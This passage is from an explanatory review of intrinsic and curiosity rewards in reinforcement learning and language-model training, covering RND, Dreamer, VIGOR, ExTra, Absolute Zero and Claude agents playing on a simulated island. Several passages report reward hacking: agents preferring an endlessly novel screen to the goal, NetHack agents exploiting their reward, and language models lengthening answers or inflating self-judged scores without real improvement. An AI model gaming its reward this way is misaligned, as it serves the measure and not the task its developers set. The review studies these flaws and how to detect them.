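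Changing the reward formula could matter as much as changing the network. Andres and colleagues reduced RND's bonus each time the agent returned to a state in the same episode, as RIDE already does. With this change and standard networks, RND solved the seven large rooms in 3.6 million frames, whereas the original version had not solved them in 30 million. It also solved the key corridor in 4.3 million frames instead of 10.8 million.

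The same adjustment weakens the case for RIDE over ICM. When both rewards included the episodic count, ICM solved the hardest map in 19 million frames and RIDE in 31 million, although ICM failed in the seven large rooms. Some of RIDE's original advantage may therefore have come from the count rather than from how RIDE measures change.

### Reaching a goal without a reward

Researchers have run the opposite experiment, keeping the objective fixed and changing only the network. They used contrastive reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a goal, such as a position or an image, but no reward for reaching it.

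The agent learns from its own experience which states tend to follow each action. It learns features for actions and for future states in the same way as C-TeC, then chooses actions whose features best match those of its goal. With ideal training, the match would equal, apart from a constant,

log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)]

where p(g | s, a) is the probability of meeting the goal later in the run after taking the action, and p(g) is how common the goal is in all the stored experience. Suppose this experience covers eight rooms equally and the goal is to be in one of them. An action that always leads there scores ln 8, or 2.08, and one that leads there half the time scores ln 4, or 1.39. The agent prefers the first action although neither brings a reward.

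The formula doesn't explain how the agent finds a goal it has never reached, since p(g) is zero in its experience. The networks have to generalize from states that resemble the goal. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) found that this can work surprisingly well. In one task, a simulated robot arm was given a single goal, an observation of a green block in the left bin. It learned to move its hand, then push the block, then pick it up, before it had ever placed the block in the bin. Once it could reach the goal reliably, it explored less.

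The paper describes the method as one that seems as if it should be terrible at exploration, and offers no clear theory of why it works. Groth and colleagues' curious robot arm pushed cubes before it lifted them, and this arm learned in a similar order without a curiosity reward. An arm usually has to reach an object before pushing it and grip it before lifting it, so the order in which a curious agent acquires skills may depend on the task as much as on the reward.

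### Networks with up to 1,024 layers

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025) used contrastive learning to study network depth (the number of layers). They trained networks with up to 1,024 layers on simulated walking and object-handling tasks, without rewards or demonstrations. Most recent work in reinforcement learning had used about two to five layers.

Making the network deeper improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task, and the agents also learned qualitatively different behaviours. The objective stayed the same, so a new behaviour alone is not evidence of a new reward. If a paper had added a curiosity bonus along with the extra layers, readers could easily have attributed the results to the bonus.

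The factors depend on the starting point. A rise in success from 1% to 50% is a factor of 50, while a rise from 40% to 80% is a factor of 2, although the two gains are similar in percentage points. The experiment also covers only the no-bonus column of the two-by-two table, so it doesn't show whether a bonus would add less in a deep network, as in the invented scores, or more.

Depth may also affect the signal the agent learns from, as well as how well it pursues its goal. In contrastive learning, the policy is trained using a learned estimate of how closely an action matches the goal. If a different network produces a different estimate, the policy receives a different signal, even though the formula has not changed. The same is true of RND and RIDE when their reward networks change, and of ICM when random features replace learned ones.

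### Stronger agents and flawed rewards

A better network improves task performance only if doing the task earns more total reward than the alternatives. In the corridor from the first section, with β = 0.1, watching the screen forever earns more in total than walking to the goal. An agent that learns poorly may find the goal by chance and keep returning to it. An agent with a better network is more likely to learn that watching the screen earns more, and its task return then falls to zero as its total return rises.

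A two-by-two test can detect a flaw in the reward if the experimenter reports both total return and task return. With a sound reward, the larger network should raise both or leave them unchanged. If it raises total return but lowers task return, the reward has a flaw that the smaller network could not exploit. The *NetHack* agents that learned to hallucinate are a related case, because only agents that survived long enough could exploit the flaw in their reward.

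### World models that alter the reward

Many intrinsic rewards depend on a world model, so changing the model can change what the agent is rewarded for. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) gave similar rewards to two kinds of agent in small grid worlds. The tabular agent received its position and direction as input and counted what followed each action. The other agent, Dreamer, learns a world model from images and represents each situation by a code it learns.

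The main map contained walls, lava that ended the episode and ice on which the agent slipped at random. The agent started in a corner room and had to pass through a narrow gap between walls and lava to reach the rest of the map. The researchers tested rewards for novelty, information gain and empowerment, and combinations of the last two.

The tabular agent discovered the most states when its reward was information gain, but it often died because it kept returning to the ice to improve its predictions and slid into the lava. When its reward was empowerment alone, it never left its starting state and never died, because it estimated higher empowerment in familiar squares than in unfamiliar ones. On any familiar floor square, the agent can step forward, turn left or turn right, and these three distinct outcomes give it about 1.58 bits of empowerment. In an unfamiliar square, it assumes at first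 that every outcome is equally likely whatever it does, so its estimated empowerment there is zero.

Adding the two rewards together worked better than using either alone when performance was judged on deaths as well as discoveries. The agent explored most of the map but avoided the ice once it had learned that it could not control its movements there.

Dreamer behaved differently. With empowerment alone it explored the whole starting room, though it still didn't get through the gap, and combining rewards brought a smaller benefit. The largest change was in the novelty reward,

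r_int = −log(N(z) / total)

where N(z) is the number of times the agent has met code z and the total covers all codes, so rarer codes earn more. For the tabular agent, each code is a fixed position and direction. Dreamer's codes keep changing as its model trains, so a familiar view can receive a new code and look novel again. Dreamer agents with the novelty reward saw the least variety and took the least varied actions, because they could collect novelty without going anywhere.

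Dreamer also had trouble with information gain when walls moved at random. In an environment without dangers, it saw varied images but rarely reached the goal because it kept watching the walls. Mantiuk and colleagues point out that, in theory, information gain should not be affected by randomness that the agent cannot reduce.

Their formula for Dreamer accounts for much of the problem. The formula, which is similar to Tinker and colleagues' curiosity reward, measures how far an observation changes the model's estimate of the current situation. That estimate changes every time the agent sees where a wall has moved, so the agent keeps earning a reward even when it has nothing left to learn about how the walls move.

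The two agents differ in more than the world model, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. The tabular agent predicted its information gain before acting, while Dreamer calculated it afterwards. The tabular agent also found the largest possible empowerment, while Dreamer's estimate assumed random actions. Dreamer saw only part of the map and trained for 1 million steps, while the tabular agent trained for 10,000. These differences could all have contributed to the results, although the changing codes explain why the same novelty formula had a different effect.

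### The environment and the body

Mantiuk and colleagues also varied the environment while keeping Dreamer's design the same. They made four kinds of grid world, with or without danger and with or without random changes. Agents first trained on intrinsic reward alone, then faced a task in a new layout. Novelty and information gain prepared them best for predictable worlds, and empowerment for unpredictable ones. Combinations of information gain and empowerment usually did at least as well as either reward alone.

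Empowerment led to nearly opposite behaviour in the two settings. In predictable worlds, the agent stayed in open areas away from walls and lava. When objects moved at random, staying still no longer kept its options open, so it roamed. An experimenter who tested only one kind of world could have mistaken the behaviour there for a general effect of empowerment.

The agent's body can also affect which behaviours it acquires. Every agent in the simulated fly study chose from the same seven fixed movements, so none could learn a new way of walking under any reward. Repeating a comparison with the same reward and network but a different body would show how much of the behaviour depends on the body. Keeping the network exactly the same is difficult, because a body with more joints needs a network with more outputs.

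### Curiosity and the wiring of a network

Curiosity can also influence the network. Francesco Poli and colleagues report this in *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*, whose abstract Bownds (2026) reprints in a blog post of the same title. They first studied 275 infants between 8 and 15 months old, then trained recurrent networks on 20 cognitive tasks.

The news site Infobae reports that the infants watched coloured shapes appear in places they could learn to predict, while the researchers tracked their eyes. An infant tended to look away when its rate of learning fell below its own average. The most curious networks followed a similar rule, it says, switching tasks when their learning slowed below a threshold, while the least curious ones switched at random.

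Here, curiosity determines which tasks a network trains on, as in CURIOUS and MAGELLAN, rather than rewarding individual actions. All the networks mastered the 20 training tasks, but those trained with curiosity did better on new tasks.

The researchers also placed the units of each network in a three-dimensional space and penalised long connections, to imitate the resources a brain needs for wiring. A simple penalty of this kind multiplies a connection's strength by its length. A connection of strength 0.5 then has a penalty of 2 if the units are four apart and 0.5 if they are one apart. Training therefore favours short connections unless a long one improves performance enough to outweigh its penalty.

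According to Infobae, the penalty alone did not produce a particularly complex network. Networks that also had curiosity developed densely connected groups of units with links between the groups. The number of connections first grew and then fell, as it does in a child's brain. When the researchers compared this curve with typical human development, networks with both features reached an equivalent age of about 20 years, while those without the combination stayed at about 9.

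Other work shows that constraints can produce some brain-like structure without curiosity. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) trained recurrent networks with several constraints based on the brain's layout, connections and functions. Some combinations led to small-world networks, in which neighbouring units are closely connected but only a few steps separate any two units. A common measure of this is

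σ = (C / C_random) / (L / L_random)

where C measures how often a unit's neighbours are connected to each other, L is the average number of steps between units, and the random values come from a comparable network with random connections. The constrained networks had values of about 1.5 to 2.5. A network with twice the clustering of a random one and equally short paths would score 2.

The two results are compatible because the studies used different constraints and measured different features. But they mean that a brain-like network is not by itself a sign of curious training. The comparison with randomly switching networks is better evidence, since those networks can have the same constraints.

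According to Infobae, Alireza Modirshanechi of the University of Göttingen raised another possibility, that networks without curiosity might develop the same features if they trained for much longer. Poli considers this less likely because both groups did about equally well on the training tasks. Equal scores don't fully answer the objection, because a wiring penalty can keep removing connections after a network has learned its tasks. A network that was only slower to develop would also look younger on the developmental curve.

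Bownds adds that reproducing selected features of the brain does not show that infants' brains develop by the same process. The infants and the networks followed similar rules for moving on, but the researchers could directly compare different levels of curiosity only in the networks.

As a further test, the researchers could record when one curious network switches tasks and give exactly the same schedule to a second network with different starting weights. If the second network developed the same wiring, a good schedule would be enough to produce it. If it didn't, the benefit would depend on each network switching when its own learning slowed.

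## Intrinsic rewards in training language models

When reinforcement learning trains a language model, the model is the policy. Yang, Jiang and colleagues describe the usual set-up in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). The environment adds no randomness, so all the variety in the answers comes from the model. The task reward usually arrives once, at the end. For a maths question, a program gives 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. For code, the checking program runs tests.

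This is a sparse reward, but pretraining on text means the model already gets some answers right. The standard algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of six answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage A of 1.41 and each wrong one −0.71. The update makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If all six are correct or all six are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

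Some intrinsic rewards replace the answer check with a measure of the model's own confidence, which makes the model more likely to give answers it already favours. Others add a bonus for unusual answers to the score, which makes the model's answers more varied.

### Rewards for confidence

Intuitor, the method that Zhao, Kang and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), rewards what they call self-certainty. At every token, the model gives a probability to each word in its vocabulary. The reward measures how far these probabilities p are from U, a distribution that makes every word equally likely:

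r_int = average over tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

With a vocabulary of two words, the reward is 0 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.51 for 0.9 and 0.1, and 1.61 for 0.99 and 0.01. Entropy minimisation, which Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues used in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), has much the same aim. Its reward is the negative of the average entropy, which gives −0.69, −0.33 and −0.06 in the same three cases. Neither method needs an answer key, and both reward a confident wrong answer as much as an equally confident right one.

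In *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduce VIGOR, which measures a model's confidence in an answer by how strongly its parameters would be adjusted to make that answer more likely. This is the length of the gradient, and VIGOR rewards answers for which it is small. The left-or-right policy from the first section shows why this favours answers that are already likely. If the policy goes left with probability p, the gradient for making left more likely has length √2 × (1 − p), which is 0.71 at p = 0.5 and 0.07 at p = 0.95.

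For an answer of T tokens, VIGOR's raw score is

S = −√T · ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the average negative log probability per token. The program ranks the answers in a group by S and spaces their rewards evenly from −1 for the worst to +1 for the best. One answer to each question therefore always earns the full reward, even if all of them are wrong.

Wen and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, on 7,500 maths problems. The table shows the models' average scores on maths and code tests and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The figures for Intuitor come from Wen and colleagues' own runs.

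| Model and reward | Maths | Code | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 48.3 | 17.0 | 36.9 |
| Checked answers | 59.2 | 22.7 | 38.2 |
| Intuitor | 57.1 | 26.8 | 24.5 |
| VIGOR | 59.1 | 28.0 | 32.7 |
| 7 billion parameters, before training | 42.6 | 9.7 | 47.2 |
| Checked answers | 67.1 | 31.5 | 43.2 |
| Intuitor | 66.5 | 38.5 | 43.0 |
| VIGOR | 69.8 | 40.4 | 43.1 |

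Models trained with the confidence rewards scored about as well on maths as models trained with checked answers, and better on code. But on MMLU-Pro, the confidence rewards lowered the smaller model's score by 12 points with Intuitor and 4 with VIGOR, while checked answers raised it slightly. The larger model lost about 4 points with every reward.

Before training, the larger model solved 43% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, while the smaller one solved 68%. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at arithmetic, so it probably often failed to give its answers in the format the test required. Training with any of the three rewards raised its score to at least 84%, and training on maths with VIGOR also quadrupled its code score. Some of these gains may therefore come from learning how to present an answer.

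### Why confidence can raise scores, and what it costs

A confidence reward can improve accuracy without adding knowledge. Suppose a model chooses between two answers to each of ten questions. On seven questions it gives the right answer 60% of the time, and on the other three it gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, so its average accuracy is 54%. If training makes it always choose the answer it currently gives more often, its accuracy rises to 70%.

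The improvement disappears if the model has more tries. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Before training, the model in this example would almost certainly find the right answer to every question within 16 tries. After training, it repeats the same answer each time, so its pass@16 is also 70%. Because it can no longer find the right answer to the other three questions, a later round of training on checked answers would have no correct answers to reinforce for them.

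Zhang and colleagues reported in *No Free Lunch* (2025) that confidence rewards improved base models early in training, but that further training made them worse than they were at the start. Models that had already learned to follow instructions improved little.

VIGOR failed in a different way when Wen and colleagues left out the factor √T. The model's answers grew much longer and its accuracy collapsed. The gradient for a long answer averages over many tokens whose contributions partly cancel, so its norm fell from about 180 for 250-token answers to about 90 for 1,000-token answers. The model could therefore raise its reward by writing more. Multiplying the norm by √T gives about 2,850 in both cases, which removes that incentive.

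A model can also supply its own reward by judging its answers, which is useful for tasks with no correct answer to check against, such as writing fiction. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that standard methods of doing this stop improving or collapse within 50 to 250 training steps. With a fixed list of criteria, the reward kept rising while the stories got no better. Their method uses a frozen copy of the original model to compare pairs of stories and introduces a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion has half the total weight.

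The model was still improving after 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. It also kept more of the variety in its output. This reward is only partly intrinsic, because the list of criteria comes from outside the model.

### Bonuses for unusual answers

Exact counts work as poorly for text as for images, because changing one word makes a new text. *CDE* (Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives a bonus for perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own answer. This is nearly the opposite of a confidence reward.

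Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, instead used the numbers inside a pretrained model as features of each answer. They based their bonus on a method that generalises visit counts. If h lists an answer's features, a common form is

r_int = √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h)

where Σ is a table built from the features of earlier answers, plus a small constant on its diagonal. If all N earlier answers had the same features as the new one, with a length of 1, and the constant is also 1, the bonus is 1/√(N + 1), almost the count bonus from the section on novelty. An answer with partly new features earns more. On a set of competition problems, their trained model solved as many within 80 tries as a model trained with GRPO solved within 256.

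Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, compare answers with a small embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers z. They give an answer y the bonus

r_int(y) = 1 − (highest cosine similarity between z and any stored answer) if y is correct, and 0 otherwise

The stored answers include earlier answers to the same question and the other answers in the current group. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and lower otherwise. A correct solution with a similarity of 0.95 to its nearest neighbour earns 0.05, and one with a similarity of 0.6 earns 0.4.

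Hu and colleagues give the bonus only for correct answers so that the model doesn't learn to produce many kinds of wrong answer. A question usually has far more wrong answers than right ones, and an unrestricted bonus would keep rewarding the model for finding new ways to be wrong, just as a screen that always shows new pictures would keep rewarding an agent for watching it.

The program adds the bonus to the advantage after GRPO has rescaled the task rewards. Adding it earlier would distort both the rewards and the bonus. Suppose a group contains only correct answers, half with a total reward of 1.00 and half with 1.02. GRPO would rescale these to −1 and +1, so the model would learn to avoid some correct solutions because they were slightly less unusual. Adding the bonus afterwards leaves the task advantage at zero and keeps the bonuses small and positive.

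The bonus does nothing when every answer to a question is wrong. In that case, ExTra cuts the failed answers at various steps and restarts the model from the most promising partial answer. It selects the partial answer with the lowest average entropy per token, smoothed over similar partial answers, assuming that a model is less uncertain while its reasoning is coherent. In a test on 600 partial answers to hard problems, entropy predicted success better than 20 other measures, but the correlation was only −0.23. By selecting for low entropy, ExTra also uses the model's confidence, but to guide the search rather than as a reward.

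Hu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with and without each part of the method. The table shows averages over six sets of maths problems.

| Method | Correct with one try | Correct within 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| Restarts only | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| Novelty bonus only | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| Both | 52.0% | 73.2% |

The novelty bonus accounts for most of the gain. Without the bonus, restarting from confident partial answers raised accuracy on one try but lowered it over 16 tries, much as a confidence reward would. Adding the bonus gave the program a wider range of partial answers to restart from, and the combination did better over 16 tries than the separate effects of the bonus and restarting would suggest.

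The improvement was largest on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, where success within 16 tries rose by 20 percentage points. That set has only 30 problems, so the increase amounts to six more problems solved. On a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, the average gains were smaller, at 1.0 points for one try and 2.6 for 16.

### Improvement from random rewards

A rise in scores after training does not show that the model learned from what the reward measured. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that contained little or no information about the right answer. The table shows how much each reward raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

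| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Answers in the expected format | 13.8 |

Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math almost three quarters as much as rewarding correct answers did. Shao and colleagues attribute this to abilities the model already had. It often reasons by writing code, and is more accurate when it does, even though it can't run the code. Training raised the share of its answers containing code from 65% to more than 90%, even with uninformative rewards. Llama and OLMo models, which don't benefit from writing code in the same way, often gained nothing from the same rewards.

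The effects of random rewards should cancel out over many updates. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains that remain to clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move in one round. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. For a token with probability 0.85, the ceiling would be 1.02, and since no probability can exceed 1, the limit never restricts its rise. The updates therefore tend to favour tokens that are already likely, so a random reward acts like a weak confidence reward. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains.

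Two replies question how much the models improved. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) argue in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* that several papers on training with little or no supervision had measured their starting models with poor settings. If the starting score is too low, a model that has only learned to answer in the right format looks as if it has learned to reason. The larger Qwen2.5 model's low arithmetic score in the VIGOR experiments fits this explanation.

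Wu, Zhang and colleagues asked in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test questions. When given the first 60% of each question, the model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It did so for none of the problems in a set published after its release. The researchers then trained models on newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in the earlier training data. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards but not with random or incorrect ones.

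These results mean that a gain on a familiar test, in one family of models, can't establish how much the models learned from the reward, though they may still learn something from a correct one. ExTra's comparison is stronger than comparing a model before and after training, since both groups trained on the same problems with correct rewards. For a confidence reward, the most useful control is a second model trained with random rewards, like the random numbers that Pathak and colleagues substituted for curiosity in *Doom*.

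### Rewards for setting useful problems

A language model can also write its own training problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, one model both sets and solves small programming puzzles. It might have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from examples. A computer runs the code to check the answers, so the solver's reward is still correctness. The intrinsic reward goes to the problem-setter. If the solver succeeds on a share p̂ of its attempts, the reward is

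r_set = 1 − p̂ if 0 < p̂ < 1, and 0 if p̂ is 0 or 1

If the solver attempts a problem eight times, the reward is 0.875 when one attempt succeeds, 0.125 when seven succeed, and zero when all or none succeed.

The average reward is highest for problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the average reward over many sets of eight attempts is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, where the second term removes the cases in which every attempt fails. This average peaks at 0.65, when p = 0.26. The scores used by GRPO would vary most on problems with an even chance of success.

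Zhao, Wu and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained without human-written problems beat the best earlier model of its kind by 1.8 points on the combined average of maths and code tests. The earlier models had learned from large sets of problems chosen by people. But the starting model had learned from a great deal of human-written code, and the researchers chose the three types of puzzle, so the system didn't decide for itself what was worth learning.

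This reward depends on difficulty, not learning progress, so the problem-setter can earn it with hard problems that teach the solver nothing. For example, a program could scramble its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess among four possible outputs. The solver would be right 25% of the time however long it trained, and the problem-setter would keep earning almost the highest reward, whereas a reward for learning progress would fall to zero.

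Induction Labs, an AI company, claims to have extended self-generated training to computer terminals, where an agent types commands. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore*, the company says its method, called intrinsic discovery, reached up to five times more diverse states than a fixed policy. The company also says that a world model trained only on the resulting experience beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at simulating a terminal.

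Both results are the company's own claims, and the promotional article gives neither the reward formula nor the benchmark scores. A fixed policy is also an easy baseline to beat, since it can't change its behaviour after seeing a state many times. The second result compares a model trained to simulate terminals with a general-purpose one, so even if it is correct, it provides little evidence of how well intrinsic discovery works compared with other ways of collecting terminal data.

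### Agents on an island with no task

All the methods so far update the model's weights to increase a reward. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) studied what a trained model does without a task, reward or weight updates. They connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received observations as text and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects.

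Thirteen agents each ran for 30 hours. Every hour, the program cleared the agent's conversation and returned the objects to their starting places, but the agent kept its text files, including one for events and another for knowledge and techniques. Since the weights stayed fixed, anything an agent learned had to be in its files.

The agents climbed hills, built towers, laid out star constellations and used the ring as a basketball hoop. One agent hopped around a circle of eight cubes without touching the ground, a rule it had set itself. Another cancelled its own record of 50 juggling catches after it worked out that the cube had never really left its hands, and then tried again under stricter rules. The agents all started from the same conditions but spent their time differently. Agent 12 drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions and never climbed onto a raised platform.

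Cloos and colleagues then gave the agents four tasks, with one hour for each, and compared them with 13 agents that had empty memory files.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
| Put objects on the highest point, the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
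| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

The twelve cubes are enough for only two towers of five, so an agent has to find more cubes to build more. Almost all the experienced agents had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this from Agent 2's files, its average fell from six towers to two, but its scores on the other tasks didn't change. When they deleted Agent 1's technique for throwing while jumping, the agent's time to land a block on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. The designers had not known that jumping made throws go higher, because a coding assistant had added that rule when it wrote the simulation.

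These deletions are good evidence that the notes caused the improvement. They also show that a wrong note can make an agent perform worse. Agent 7 had wrongly recorded that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers once the researchers deleted this note.

The comparison shows that experience on the island helped, but it doesn't show that play helped more than other experience would have. To test that, the researchers would need a third group with the same memory files that spent 30 hours on assigned tasks or on a systematic survey of the island.

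### How much the prompt and the model contributed

The agents had no task, but a file described them as naturally curious and easily bored, with a love of exploring and learning. The instructions for the knowledge file suggested labelling entries as verified facts, mistakes or hypotheses, and noting what evidence would confirm or refute a hypothesis. An agent that follows this advice will produce notes that look like records of experiments.

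To test the effect of describing the agents as curious, Cloos and colleagues ran five more Opus agents without that description and with a shorter system prompt, and counted how many kinds of activity they took up. But the four later tasks compared only agents with the full instructions, so they don't show whether an agent not described as curious would learn as much.

The agents also needed help to stay active. Whenever one stopped, the program prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted. In earlier trials without the hourly restart, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Some of the variety in the main experiment may therefore come from 30 fresh starts, each with a list of what the agent had already done.

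The agents' play differed greatly depending on the underlying model. Cloos and colleagues had a language model read ten hours of activity from agents based on three Claude models, with the models' names removed. It scored each episode for four signs of play: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and activity for its own sake. Total scores rose from Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, to Sonnet 4.5 and then to Opus 4.7, which scored about five times as high as Haiku on each sign. Because the totals add up scores from all episodes, an agent can score higher by playing more often or more elaborately. The researchers also ran five agents each with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, and report that the tendency to play varied between models.

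Bowling, basketball and Orion come from human culture, which the models learned about from text. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples can't fully explain the behaviour, because the agents acquired knowledge of an unfamiliar world and used it later. That argument works for the techniques but less well for the choice of activities, since a model that has read about bored, curious characters could imitate what one would do with twelve cubes.

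### Whether sampling is curiosity

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that current language-model agents explore by chance, not out of curiosity. An agent's weights are fixed while it runs, so the same input text always gives the same probabilities for the next token. Making its choices more random, searching over several lines of reasoning or retrieving documents changes only the input or how the program samples from those probabilities.

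They would reserve the word "curious" for systems that meet four conditions:

1. The system predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Those predictions improve during the interaction, because of what the system observes.
3. The system chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement lasts after the observations have left the model's input.

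A fifth condition, for open-ended curiosity, is that the system decides for itself what to investigate. In the paper's example, an agent studying a new material counts as curious if it predicts what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, runs the most informative experiment and uses the result in its next steps. An agent that generates many hypotheses and tests them in any order is only sampling.

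The first condition rules out most of the intrinsic rewards in this section. Self-certainty, entropy and perplexity all depend on the model's own output, as does ExTra's bonus, apart from its check for correctness. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that varied answers are useful, but a model can produce them without learning anything about how the world responds. This distinction helps explain why random rewards produced much of the improvement that correct rewards did in some models, since both mostly changed how often the model used abilities it already had.

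Their claim about fixed functions is less convincing as a general argument. The RL² agent in the section on learned rewards also had fixed weights after training, yet it learned about each new environment through its memory, and a language model can do something similar through in-context learning. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning can meet the first two conditions, with some limits. They object that the agent doesn't normally choose actions in order to learn, and that it loses what it learned when the text leaves its input. Elmoznino and colleagues' curiosity reward addresses the first objection, at least where one action doesn't affect the next.

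Memory files address the second condition. The island agents kept their knowledge through 29 restarts and lost particular abilities when the researchers deleted the matching notes. Amayuelas and colleagues propose almost the same test for the fourth condition, but would measure prediction accuracy instead of task success. The island agents also chose their own activities, as the fifth condition requires, although only within a world and a set of actions that the researchers designed.

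The third condition is the hardest to judge. One agent noticed that throws made during a jump went unusually far, predicted that a throw made while falling would go less far, and confirmed this with a test. That looks like acting in order to learn, whereas Agent 12's 25 drawing sessions do not, because it already knew how to place cubes. The agents' experiments also didn't always lead to correct conclusions. One agent concluded that the ring flew further because of its aerodynamic shape, which can't be right because the simulation has no air.

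Amayuelas and colleagues suggest offering an agent actions that are equally useful for its task but differ in how informative they are. A curious agent should prefer the more informative action, and should lose that preference when the experimenter removes its reward for learning. The island agents had no such reward, but researchers could run a similar test by changing the agents' instructions. They could ask each agent to predict the result of every throw, then compare agents that were told they were curious with agents that were not. If both groups chose the throws they were least sure about, the preference would come from the model and not from the prompt.
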